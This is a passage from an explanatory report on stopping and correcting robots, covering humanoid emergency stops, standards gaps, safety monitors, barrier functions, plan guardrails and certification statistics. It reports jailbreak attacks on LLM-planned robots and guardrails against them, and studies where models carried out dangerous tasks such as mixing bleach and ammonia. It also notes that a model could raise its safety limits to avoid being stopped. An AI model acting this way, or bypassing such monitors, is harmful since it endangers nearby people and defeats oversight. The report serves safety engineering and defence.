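The last column is an interpretation of the levels, not part of the scale. In one variant of level 3, the joints keep enough power to finish the move after the main supply fails, which requires a backup battery or something similar. The drawback of level 4 is that it restricts every step the robot takes. A robot walking towards someone already has its weight moving in their direction, so it would have to slow down or stop before it was close enough to fall on them. Handing a person a cup would be especially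 difficult.

### How Digit's stop has changed

A safety device can introduce a new danger, as happened with Digit, a humanoid robot that Agility Robotics builds for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop for protection. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if communication between the two failed. A robot with a wireless stop should react to a lost link, as the previous section explained, but when the robot stands on two legs, an abrupt reaction can be more dangerous than the lost link itself.

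Agility Robotics responded by moving the safety controller onto its Digit robot, where it could work without a radio link. The company announced this change in March 2025, along with a category 1 stop and stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless control unit. The company said Digit could now come to a controlled stop before losing power, even when communication failed. It still didn't consider this enough to guarantee people's safety, and it kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

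Tech Briefs (2025) reported on a talk that year by Melonee Wise, the company's chief product officer, who said the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a robot. She also said there were no "cooperatively safe" humanoids, meaning robots that can share a space with people but don't handle the same objects at the same time. Wise had a product to sell, and her company had just announced a stop button, so her remark is best taken as a criticism of the industry in general. But she was also conceding that Digit wasn't ready to leave its enclosure.

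Humanoids can't simply copy the wheeled robots that already drive around warehouses, which stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping when someone comes too close. A humanoid has to balance, and it can't avoid all contact because people buy it to touch and move things.

Agility introduced its next model, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). When the robot detects a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Getting down before the person arrives is sensible because the robot might otherwise fall on them, though the article likens the movement to cowering in fear.

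techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* adds that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone gets too close, and that lights and sounds tell people what the robot is about to do. The robot weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass is also about 0.9 metres up, a fall would release around 1,140 joules, twice as much as in the example above, and more if it was carrying one of the 22.7-kilogram loads it can lift. So it matters a great deal how reliably it sits down, and how quickly.

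All of this comes from the manufacturer, and a promotional video can't show how often the response fails. An independent test would need people to approach the robot from different directions and at different speeds while it is in mid-stride, carrying a load or standing on a slippery floor. techAU also treats the safety claims as unproven outside the company's publicity. In March 2026 Agility, as the company now calls itself, said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year, but by September it expected early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year.

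### What the standards leave out

Buyers have no published safety standard for humanoids against which to check such claims. Prather and Keller found that the specialised safety standards for robots assume, usually without stating it, that the base is fixed or statically stable. They identified one exception, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, whose scope could include legged machines. But the only cause of instability it considers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

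*ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI, describes the same problem from industry's perspective. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots but not industrial sites.

Some gaps come from the way engineers measure safety. Standards usually rate a protective function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. Agility Robotics says that Digit's safety controller supports functions at performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. That figure is useful for judging the electronics that order a stop, but it doesn't measure how often the robot stops without falling. The robot could slip on a wet kitchen floor even if its controller,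 motors and sensors all worked as designed. Prather and Keller argue that engineers should measure balance by how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks under particular conditions, much as developers of driverless cars also look for dangers that arise without any part breaking.

There were no standard tests for this when they wrote. They suggest pushing a robot while it stands, making it walk over slopes and obstacles, loading it with different weights, and knocking it over to see where it lands and whether it can get up. Passing would be good evidence, but nobody could test every combination of floor, load and disturbance, and the group acknowledges that good results don't prove the robot will do as well at work.

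Existing rules can also conflict with the movements a humanoid needs to stay upright. Under many standards, a stop must not create new hazards, but a robot recovering its balance may have to step sideways or swing an arm, and could hit somebody. A standard for humanoids would have to specify how much of this is acceptable, which probably depends on whether the robot works among trained staff or in a family kitchen.

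ISO 25785-1 is the main attempt to fill these gaps. It applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20) and gave no expected publication date. National standards bodies normally still have to vote on a later draft, so publication before 2027 seems unlikely. A second part, on fitting such robots into a workplace, is to follow.

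Manufacturers are helping to write the standard. According to Tech Briefs, the leaders of the American delegation included employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. They know better than most how these machines fail, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own robots can meet. Such interests are normal in standards work, and they are a good reason for independent laboratories to check the tests.

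The draft ISO standard covers only workplaces that restrict or exclude the public. It leaves out household, medical, surgical and airborne robots, robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator, and the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. Prather and Keller say that ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise instability and refers to tests developed for wheelchairs. Those tests don't deal with a robot that balances itself and moves its feet, so a walking household robot could still lack suitable stability rules after ISO publishes the new standard.

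### The safe state depends on the moment

Switching off a robot can also be dangerous when the robot can't fall over, because it may drop what it is holding. According to a report on grippers cited by Prather and Keller, a gripper should not drop its load when it loses power. On an arm bolted to the floor, springs that hold the gripper closed may be enough. On a humanoid, the load also affects balance. A 5-kilogram pot held 40 centimetres in front of a 65-kilogram robot moves their combined centre of mass about 3 centimetres forwards. If the robot plans its stop while holding the pot and then drops it, the plan will be wrong about the centre of mass by that amount.

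The study group expects future humanoids to hold people as well, for example while helping an older person out of bed. If power fails during the lift, brakes can keep the arms from dropping the person, but the person is left hanging, perhaps with the robot's forearm pressing on their chest. Someone nearby needs a way to lower the arms by hand. In surgery, the right response can change from one minute to the next. Holding an instrument still is often sensible, but less so if the patient moves. Opening the instrument's jaws might free trapped tissue or release a clamp that was stopping a bleed.

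Drones are the clearest example, because a hovering drone stays in the air only while its rotors turn. A 1-kilogram drone that loses power at 50 metres falls with about 490 joules, ignoring air resistance, close to the energy of the falling humanoid. Landing at once is much better than cutting the power over an empty field, but not over a motorway, where hovering keeps the drone clear of the traffic until its battery runs low.

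| Robot and moment | If all power goes off | A better response | When that response is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid carrying hot water | It falls and spills the water | Stop gently, put the pot down, then kneel | A child is standing where it would kneel |
| Arm lifting a patient | The patient may drop or hang | Hold, then lower slowly | The patient is not yet over the bed |
| Surgical robot gripping tissue | The grip may open or lock | Hold still until a surgeon takes over | The patient moves |
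| Drone in flight | It drops | Land nearby | There are people or traffic below |

Driverless cars have a similar requirement, called the minimal risk condition, and a car can also be dangerous if it stops in the wrong place. For all these machines, either a person must choose the safe state in advance or the robot must compute it when needed.

A safe state chosen in advance is easier to test and explain than one the robot computes. A drone operator can set a return height above the local trees before take-off, and a hospital can decide that its lifting robot will always hold and wait. The robot then needs little information to act, but it will do the same thing in situations nobody thought of. A robot that computes its safe state can take account of the child behind the counter or the pot in its hands, but it has to detect the child, determine that the pot is full and finish the calculation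 in time, perhaps while some of its equipment is failing.

While everything is working normally, the robot can keep calculating a stopping plan for its current situation and store the latest one that passes a safety check. If its cameras or main computer then fail, it carries out the stored plan instead of calculating a new one. For a walking robot, that plan might include the next two footsteps and a kneel. The plan would go out of date quickly, because a robot moving at one metre a second covers half a metre in half a second, and a child can move just as far in that time. If the main computer has failed, another part of the robot has to hold the plan and have enough power and control over the legs to carry it out.

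## Which part of the robot should be able to stop it?

The part of the robot that holds the stored stopping plan may also have to overrule a main computer that is running normally but giving bad commands. For instance, the learned policy might direct the robot to carry a pot of hot water towards a child because the vision system has classified the child as a chair. Engineers can give the power to stop the robot to any of four parts: a safety controller, a monitor that checks commands on their way to the motors, a guardrail that checks plans before the robot acts on them, or the AI model itself. If a robot has all four, its designers have to decide which one can override the others.

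### A safety controller with fixed limits

Many times a second, the safety controller reads a few signals, such as the state of the stop buttons, the speed of each joint and whether a laser scanner has detected something nearby. It compares each one with a limit that an engineer set before the robot went into service. If a signal crosses its limit, the controller stops the robot through the same path as the emergency stop button, usually within a few tens of milliseconds.

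The safety controller can easily lose its independence from the main software. If it shares a power supply with the main computer, one fault can disable both. If the main software can change the controller's speed limits, a bug could raise them, as could a model acting to avoid being stopped. Designers usually guard against this by letting the main computer read the limits but not change them.

The controller is limited by how little information it has about the room. A scanner mounted at shin height may detect an object 80 centimetres away, but it can't distinguish a toddler from a laundry basket, so the robot stops for both. A robot could also slowly tip boiling water onto a cat on the counter without exceeding any limit the controller checks.

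### A monitor between the policy and the motors

A monitor can use more information than this and still leave the learned policy out of the final decision. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complicated controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers have verified. On a household robot, the complicated controller would be the learned policy, and the simple one might only brake.

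At each check, the monitor calculates the worst state the robot could reach before the next check. If the simple controller could still bring the robot safely to rest from that state, the monitor passes the policy's command through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a wheeled robot is moving at 1 metre a second towards a person who is standing still. It can speed up or brake at 2 metres per second squared, it has to stay half a metre away, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The worst thing the policy could do before the next check is accelerate as hard as possible. The robot would then cover 0.11 metres, reach 1.2 metres a second and need another 0.36 metres to brake. The monitor therefore has to switch to the braking controller when the gap falls below

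0.5 + 0.11 + 0.36 = 0.97 metres.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works or what it was trained on. A manufacturer could replace the policy every week, and the calculation would still hold as long as the motors and brakes stayed the same.

The switch is abrupt, though, and the robot will lurch between the two controllers unless the monitor requires some extra margin before handing control back. The calculation is also much harder for a walking robot, and the stoppability monitors described earlier learn from data to estimate whether it can still stop. That may be the only practical approach, but it puts a learned component back into the part of the system that was supposed to be simple.

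A control barrier function does a similar job more smoothly, by adjusting the policy's commands instead of replacing them. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The safety margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it has to shrink, so it never falls below zero.

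For the robot approaching a person, h can be the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − d_min − v²/(2a),

where d is the gap, d_min is the half-metre the robot must keep, v is its speed and a is its strongest braking. If the policy asks for an acceleration u towards the person, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the largest acceleration the filter can allow:

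u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

With the same robot at 1 metre a second and α set to 2 per second, the limit works out as follows.

| Gap to the person | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.25 m | Any acceleration the motors can produce |
| 1.25 m | 0.50 m | Holding the same speed, but no acceleration |
| 1.00 m | 0.25 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 0.75 m | 0 | Full braking at 2 m/s², which stops the robot half a metre away |

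The filter picks the command within the limit that is closest to the policy's output. For an arm with seven joints, this means solving a small optimisation problem at each step, which a modern processor can do hundreds of times a second.

The guarantee holds only if the filter's numbers are accurate. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second would cover 0.8 metres while it braked, so h needs another term for the person's movement. On a wet floor, the true value of a is lower. If the vision system places the child two metres away when she is one metre away, the filter will use the wrong distance and let the robot speed up. An engineer also has to write a separate h for each hazard. That is feasible for distance, joint speed or the tilt of a liquid, but on a humanoid there may be times when no command satisfies both the distance and balance limits.

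### A guardrail that checks plans

Some household rules are hard to write as formulas, such as staying out of the bathroom while someone is in it or not parking in front of the back door during a fire. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a system that checks a robot's plans against rules written in ordinary language. It is for robots whose planner is a language model, and it works in four steps.

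1. Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a set of general rules and a list of the commands the robot can carry out, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. In the tests the rules were to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone, and to stay away from hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of the objects and regions it has found. The map also records which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each.
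3. A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the rules and the map and works out what each rule means in this particular place. In one example the map contained a person, a drill and a doorway. The model produced three constraints: never go to the person, never inspect the drill, and after going to the doorway, leave it again.
4. A conventional program translates the proposed plan into the same logical notation and steps through it, one action at a time. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program withholds it.

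The model that writes the constraints never reads the user's request, so a user can't persuade it to drop a rule. People have learned to "jailbreak" language models, which means wording a request so that the model does something it would normally refuse. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the planner complies. The requests included knocking a shelf onto a bystander and blocking an emergency exit.

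The RoboGuard guardrail cut the success rate of these attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attackers could also read the map and the guardrail's internal constraints. The robot could still do all ten harmless tasks in the test, so RoboGuard wasn't just blocking everything.

The final check rigorously compares the plan with the constraints, but those constraints come from a language model. In the doorway example, the model reasoned that the robot must leave immediately, but the formula it wrote requires only that the robot leave eventually. A robot could block the exit for ten minutes and still comply. The constraints were also much better when the model reasoned before answering. In tests on an office building, the attack success rate was 4.3% with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. Without reasoning and with more random output, the rate reached 25.7%. In the drill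 example, a model that skipped the reasoning left out the person.

RoboGuard also can't write a constraint about something that isn't on the map. On a real wheeled robot, Ravichandran and colleagues asked the planner to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so the guardrail let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the collision. This is fast enough for a slow robot in an empty corridor, but when a child runs into a kitchen, the robot has to detect her, update the map and run a language model on about 4,000 tokens of text before the guardrail can block an action. That probably takes a second or more, and the pot may already be moving by then.

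A robot that hasn't started moving can stay where it is if its plan is rejected. But one that is already holding hot water needs a safe alternative, and a message that the plan breaks a rule doesn't provide one.

Fewer unsafe actions get past a guardrail when the planner is better. *LEASH* (2026) describes a newer guardrail that reviews a robot's actions before the robot carries them out. When the planner was GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got through. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the planner, 13 got through, even though Gemini sometimes did not follow the safety policy. A guardrail that misses some share of unsafe actions will let more through if the planner keeps proposing them.

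Vision-language-action models are a harder case because they may not produce a list of steps, such as "go to the sink", for a guardrail to check. Ravichandran and colleagues say these models will need their own guardrails.

### Training the model to stop itself

If the model that controls the robot could recognise danger reliably, it could refuse a dangerous task or stop halfway through. Google DeepMind has been working on this with robot constitutions, which are lists of written rules given to a model along with its task. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and looks for rules that work better across many situations. It also introduces ASIMOV, a set of test questions about whether an action is safe.

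In one experiment, a program automatically amended a constitution generated by a model, and the model's score rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's first models of that name, defines this kind of score as the share of questions on which the model's safety judgement matches a human's. Even with the amended constitution, the model disagreed with people on about one question in five.

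Part of the difficulty is that constitutions are vague. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) gives robot planners a constitution with 63 rules. One rule is to "always prioritize the safety of myself and others" around hazardous materials. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how close a robot carrying hot water may come to a child, or whose safety comes first if the robot has to choose between dropping the pot and damaging its own arm.

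Google DeepMind has since extended ASIMOV several times. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes version 2.0, which adds generated videos, more scenarios based on real injuries, and questions about physical limits. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) also trained models to write out their reasoning about safety constraints before answering, so that people can read it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

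The latest release, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures how well a model resists dangerous requests in disguise. It came out on 10 November 2026 along with a new robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of these requests, compared with 82% for Google's earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relies on a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The two reports may be quoting different measures. Both sets of figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them. UA.News says the test has 1,500 prompts, so a score of 98.8% would mean about 18 successful attacks.

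A model that refuses a dangerous request in chat may also still carry it out when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same five dangerous tasks, first as text and then with control of a two-armed robot. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, which produces toxic gas. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in a chat, but only between 18% and 25% when they controlled the robot in simulation. Six of the models then controlled a real robot by moving its grippers, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials.

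Some models failed to recognise the object, and others recognised it but didn't connect it with the danger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of its 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those. In 174 real trials where a model put the can on the burner, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raise these hazards in a chat.

The timing of the refusals matters most for stopping a robot. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun, and in 11 of those the clue was already visible in the first image. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the models check for harm at the start and rarely again. The study was small, used one wording for each task, and had hazards that were present from the start. It doesn't show what the models would do if a child walked in halfway through a task, but it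 gives little reason to rely on them to notice.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's model is designed to keep watching for people, and that it halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. They don't say how often it fails. They report that when the model had to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would matter near people, since an adult walks about one and a half metres in that time, though the figure doesn't measure how quickly the model reacts.

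Google reports that reviewing Gemini Robotics 2.5's reasoning while the robot acts increased safe task completion by 43% when people were close. Depending on the starting rate, that could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%, and a robot at 86% would be far safer than one at 43%. UA.News reports that the model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands to the robot.

*Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the limits of an earlier version of Google DeepMind's models. They are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but the company says this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It recommends several layers of protection because no single layer is perfect.

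### Which layer should have the final say?

The layers that react fastest have the least information about the room, while the slowest have the most and are the hardest to certify. The speeds below are rough and may differ for a particular robot.

| Where the power to stop sits | Speed | Hazards it can recognise | Can the AI model affect it? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Tens of milliseconds | A pressed button, an object too close, a joint moving too fast | No, if it has its own hardware and locked limits | It stops for a laundry basket and misses a spill |
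| Simplex monitor or barrier function | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Anything an engineer has turned into a formula, such as distance or tilt | Only through shared sensor data, such as a wrong distance | It calculates correctly from a wrong measurement |
| Guardrail on plans | Probably a second or more for each plan | Anything on the map that a written rule covers | The planner can't change the rules, but may share the map | A person is missing from the map, or a rule loses its meaning in translation |
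| The model itself | From under a second to several seconds | Potentially anything, including a hot pot or a frightened child | Yes, completely | It recognises the object but not the danger |

It is safer to let every layer stop the robot, and to let no layer cancel a stop started by one closer to the motors. The model has the most information, but it shouldn't have the final say, because some of the situations in which a robot most needs to stop are those in which the model is wrong. Under this arrangement, the model can stop the robot because a pot is hot, which the safety controller can't detect, but it can't keep the robot moving after the controller has detected someone too close. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes part of this arrangement, in which the model's reasoning about safety can trigger simpler systems such as collision avoidance.

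Four layers will produce more needless stops than one, which is a drawback because some robots can fall or spill something when they stop. Engineers could store two tested stops in the safety controller, an abrupt one and a gentler one for carrying liquids, and let the model choose between them. The gentler stop takes slightly longer. If the controller always keeps enough distance for it, a wrong choice by the model might spill the liquid but shouldn't cause a collision.

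### How engineers show that a stop works

The layer that can override all the others needs strong evidence that it will work. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e, according to how often they fail dangerously, for example by not stopping the robot when they should. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour.

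Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such a low rate. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

The tester therefore needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ an hour. One robot would have to run day and night for more than 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but a single failure would raise the requirement to roughly 4.7 million hours. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the stricter end of level d, takes 30 million hours with no failures.

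The same rule applies to trials, with the number of trials in place of T. On the real robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests that Ravichandran and colleagues tried. That is a good result, but it is also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 8%.

Manufacturers calculate a safety controller's failure rate from its parts, because measuring it directly could take centuries. A stop circuit with a single channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or about 3.8 times in a million hours, would only meet level b. If the circuit has a second, independent channel, and the system tests both every day and stops the robot when it finds a fault, the robot is unprotected only when both channels fail on the same day. The chance of that is less than one in a billion for each hour of operation.

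Some faults, such as a power surge or a design mistake, affect both channels at once. If 2% of dangerous failures do this, they happen about 7.6 times in 100 million hours, far more often than the two channels failing separately on the same day. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into keeping the channels different and into reviewing the software, because both channels can contain the same bug.

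### Why learned person detection is hard to certify

A safety-rated laser scanner suits this method fairly well. It measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and doesn't need to recognize people. A laboratory can test it with dark, shiny or narrow objects.

A neural network that recognises people in camera images has to decide whether a person is there, and it can be wrong even when the hardware is working. It may miss a child under a blanket, for example, and a failure rate calculated from the robot's parts won't include that miss. In the robot trials by Sun and colleagues, two OpenAI models described a baby doll as "a white bag-like object" or a bag of pink food. Those were general-purpose models, not dedicated person detectors, but the example shows how a system can have a clear image of an object and still misclassify it.

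Suppose people walk into a household robot's path ten times an hour. To miss someone at most once in a million hours, the robot could miss only one approach in ten million. Showing this by testing would take 30 million approaches without a miss. A detector that catches 99.9% of approaches would miss someone about every 100 hours.

Having many images of each approach should help the robot, but a network that misses a child in a dinosaur costume in one image will probably miss her in the next one too. A second copy of the network will have the same blind spot, so it adds much less protection than a second channel adds to a stop circuit. A different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner or radar, adds more protection than a second copy.

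The test conditions also have to resemble those where the robot will work. Millions of hours in well-lit warehouses are weak evidence of how it will perform in a dim hallway with a crawling baby. And if the manufacturer retrains the network, the new version may have different blind spots, so the old test hours are weaker evidence for it.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, says that its Halos system for robots can help certify machines that rely on AI. The system has a small safety processor, physically isolated from the main one, with its own power supply and clock. The company describes this processor as capable of SIL 3, a grade in another safety standard that corresponds to performance level e. The processor has the benefits of a separate safety controller, but the grade covers only the processor and how NVIDIA developed it, not how often a neural network running on the main processor fails to detect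 a person.

For the network, NVIDIA adds a monitor that checks for camera images unlike those in the training data, as well as blocked cameras, lost connections and other faults. If the lights go out or steam covers a lens, the monitor raises an alert, and the robot falls back on its ordinary onboard safety functions. This applies a version of the Simplex idea to perception instead of movement. The monitor should catch many failures caused by bad conditions, but it may not catch the error if the network misclassifies a child in an image that looks normal.

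Halos also includes a route to certification. NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether a manufacturer has built the system into its robot correctly. The manufacturer then takes the laboratory's certificate to an independent body, such as TÜV Rheinland, for final approval. Agility is using this laboratory for the software that detects people around its Digit robot. The inspection could save a lot of repeated work, but NVIDIA is inspecting the use of its own products, so the independent body still needs to examine the evidence on person detection for itself.

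In one of NVIDIA's examples, that evidence determines whether a driverless forklift's onboard safety functions stay on inside a lorry trailer. Driverless forklifts often slow down or stop there because their sensors treat the walls and cargo as obstacles. Cameras around the loading area track the workers, and when they detect nobody in the area, the system temporarily mutes the safety functions so that the forklift can work at full speed. It turns them back on when a worker enters the area. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

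Letting a camera system mute a forklift's own sensors reverses the arrangement in which no layer can cancel a stop from one closer to the motors. If the cameras miss a worker and the system mutes those sensors, the worker loses protection that existed before the cameras were installed. A system that can only add stops leaves a worker it misses no worse off than before.

The system passes on only high-confidence camera events and discards any that arrive late. Both steps keep the forklift from reacting to bad data, but they could also discard the event that showed a worker walking in. The monitor for lost connections may catch some of these cases. Before muting anything, a warehouse would need to know how often, and under what conditions, the cameras miss a worker in the loading area. NVIDIA's account doesn't give a detection failure rate or the number of test hours.

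## How can people correct a robot without shutting it down?

Stopping a robot prevents the immediate harm but leaves the job unfinished, and the robot may make the same mistake next time. People often want a milder correction. If a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, someone can push the arm down, tell the robot to keep the mug lower, or take over the controls. Any of these can change what the robot does now, and engineers can also use the correction to change what it does in the future.

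### What a robot can learn from a push

Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under a common method called impedance control, the motors behave like springs and dampers that tie the arm to its planned path. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns to the path when they let go. Someone who wants the robot to carry a mug lower has to hold the arm down all the way across the table.

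Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), argue that a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot scores each possible path on a few features, such as its height above the table or its distance from a person. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and follows the path with the highest score. A push changes the weights while the robot is still moving:

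1. The robot measures the force of the push.
2. It estimates the path the person wants by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. The bend spreads smoothly along the path, so one push affects more than the point where it happened.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

The update rule is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path),

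where α sets how much a single push counts.

Suppose the features are the length of the path and its average height, both in metres. The weight on length starts at −1 and the weight on height at 0, so the robot prefers short paths and ignores height. It plans a path 1.0 metre long and 0.5 metres high, and a push bends this into one 1.1 metres long and 0.3 metres high. With α set to 3, the new weights are

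length: −1 + 3 × (1.1 − 1.0) = −0.7
height: 0 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.6

| Path | Length | Height | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Path implied by the push | 1.1 m | 0.3 m | −1.10 | −0.95 |
| A still lower path | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | −1.20 | −0.90 |

The robot now chooses the lowest path, although the person pushed the arm only part of the way there. The penalty for length has also shrunk, but the person never asked for longer routes. Pushing the arm down happened to make the path longer. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a follow-up, tests a restricted version that updates only the feature most closely related to the correction. In this example that would be height, and the robot would still choose the lowest path. The follow-up also deals with unintended pushes, which in a home might come from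 someone brushing past the arm.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that people tend to push in ways that improve the path by their own standards and use no more force than they need. This assumption seems fair for someone calmly adjusting the height of a mug. It is less plausible for a parent who shoves the arm away from a child, because the parent wants the arm gone and isn't indicating the best route to the table.

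Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The participants had to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table, or steer it away from a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned than when it used plain impedance control, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood the task, the learning robot scored 5.1 and the other 1.7.

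However, the learning robot was no easier to predict. It scored 4.7 for predictability, while plain impedance control scored 4.9, a difference small enough to be chance. This is a drawback near people, because someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a child needs to know where the arm will go next.

The test was also easier than correcting a robot in a real kitchen. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the path they were supposed to want. The robot already had the relevant features, so it never had to work out whether someone pushed it away from the table edge because of the edge, the laptop or a child underneath. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a correction should carry over to other tasks. For example, a person might want the robot to keep a full mug low but not mind how high it carries an empty one.

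### Correcting a robot by voice

A person can push a robot only when it is within reach, and a push is a poor way to express a rule such as "never carry drinks over the laptop". Speech can express the rule, but the robot has to turn the words into movement. In 2024 Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues demonstrated one way to do this with a system called Yell At Your Robot. An upper model gives short instructions in ordinary language, and a lower model turns each instruction into movements. When a person speaks, their words replace the upper model's instruction. The researchers then retrain the upper model on the recorded corrections so that it gives better instructions. In Hi Robot, a 2025 system from some of the same researchers, the upper model first interprets what the person says, so people don't have to phrase a correction as a command the lower model can follow.

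Newer robot policies can also take instructions in words. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes a request such as "make me an espresso", writes out its next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and generates movements to match. A person could therefore redirect the robot partway through a task by changing the request or the sub-task. In the experiments, though, people corrected the robot by remote control, so the results don't show how well it would respond to a voice. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses a different kind of model for humanoids in shops, with one part that handles images and language and another that generates the movements.

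Verbal corrections are less exact than pushing the robot. Someone who says "lower" hasn't specified how much lower, and the part of the model that moves the arm can follow only the kinds of instruction it has learned. A correction may also conflict with the original request, as when someone who asked for a mug says "leave it there". Most of these models, as Tsai and colleagues noted, don't give any instruction priority over another. Something outside the model therefore has to ensure that the robot follows the later instruction, at least when that instruction is to do less.

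Speech is also a slow way to correct a robot. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a word after hearing it, and the upper model updates its instruction once a second. A correction could then take up to 1.3 seconds to reach the lower model, which may already have planned its next second of movement.

### Why a correction may have to wait

Most vision-language-action models plan movements in batches, called action chunks, because large models run too slowly to choose each small movement separately. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses a model called π0.5, which plans 50 actions at a time. The robot carries out 50 actions a second, so each chunk determines its movements for one second unless something discards the remaining actions. In the baseline tests, the robot carried out 25 actions and then paused for a new plan.

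A robot's reaction time depends on when the person intervenes. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from L, the time from capturing an image to receiving a new plan, and E, the time the robot spends carrying out each plan before asking for another. If the robot pauses while the model plans, the reaction time is between L and 2L + E. If it keeps moving, the range is L to L + E. Every value in each range is equally likely, so the average is the midpoint.

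With L at 0.1 seconds and 50 actions a second, the formulas give these reaction times:

| How the robot uses each plan | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out 50 actions, then pauses to plan | 0.10 s | 0.65 s | 1.20 s |
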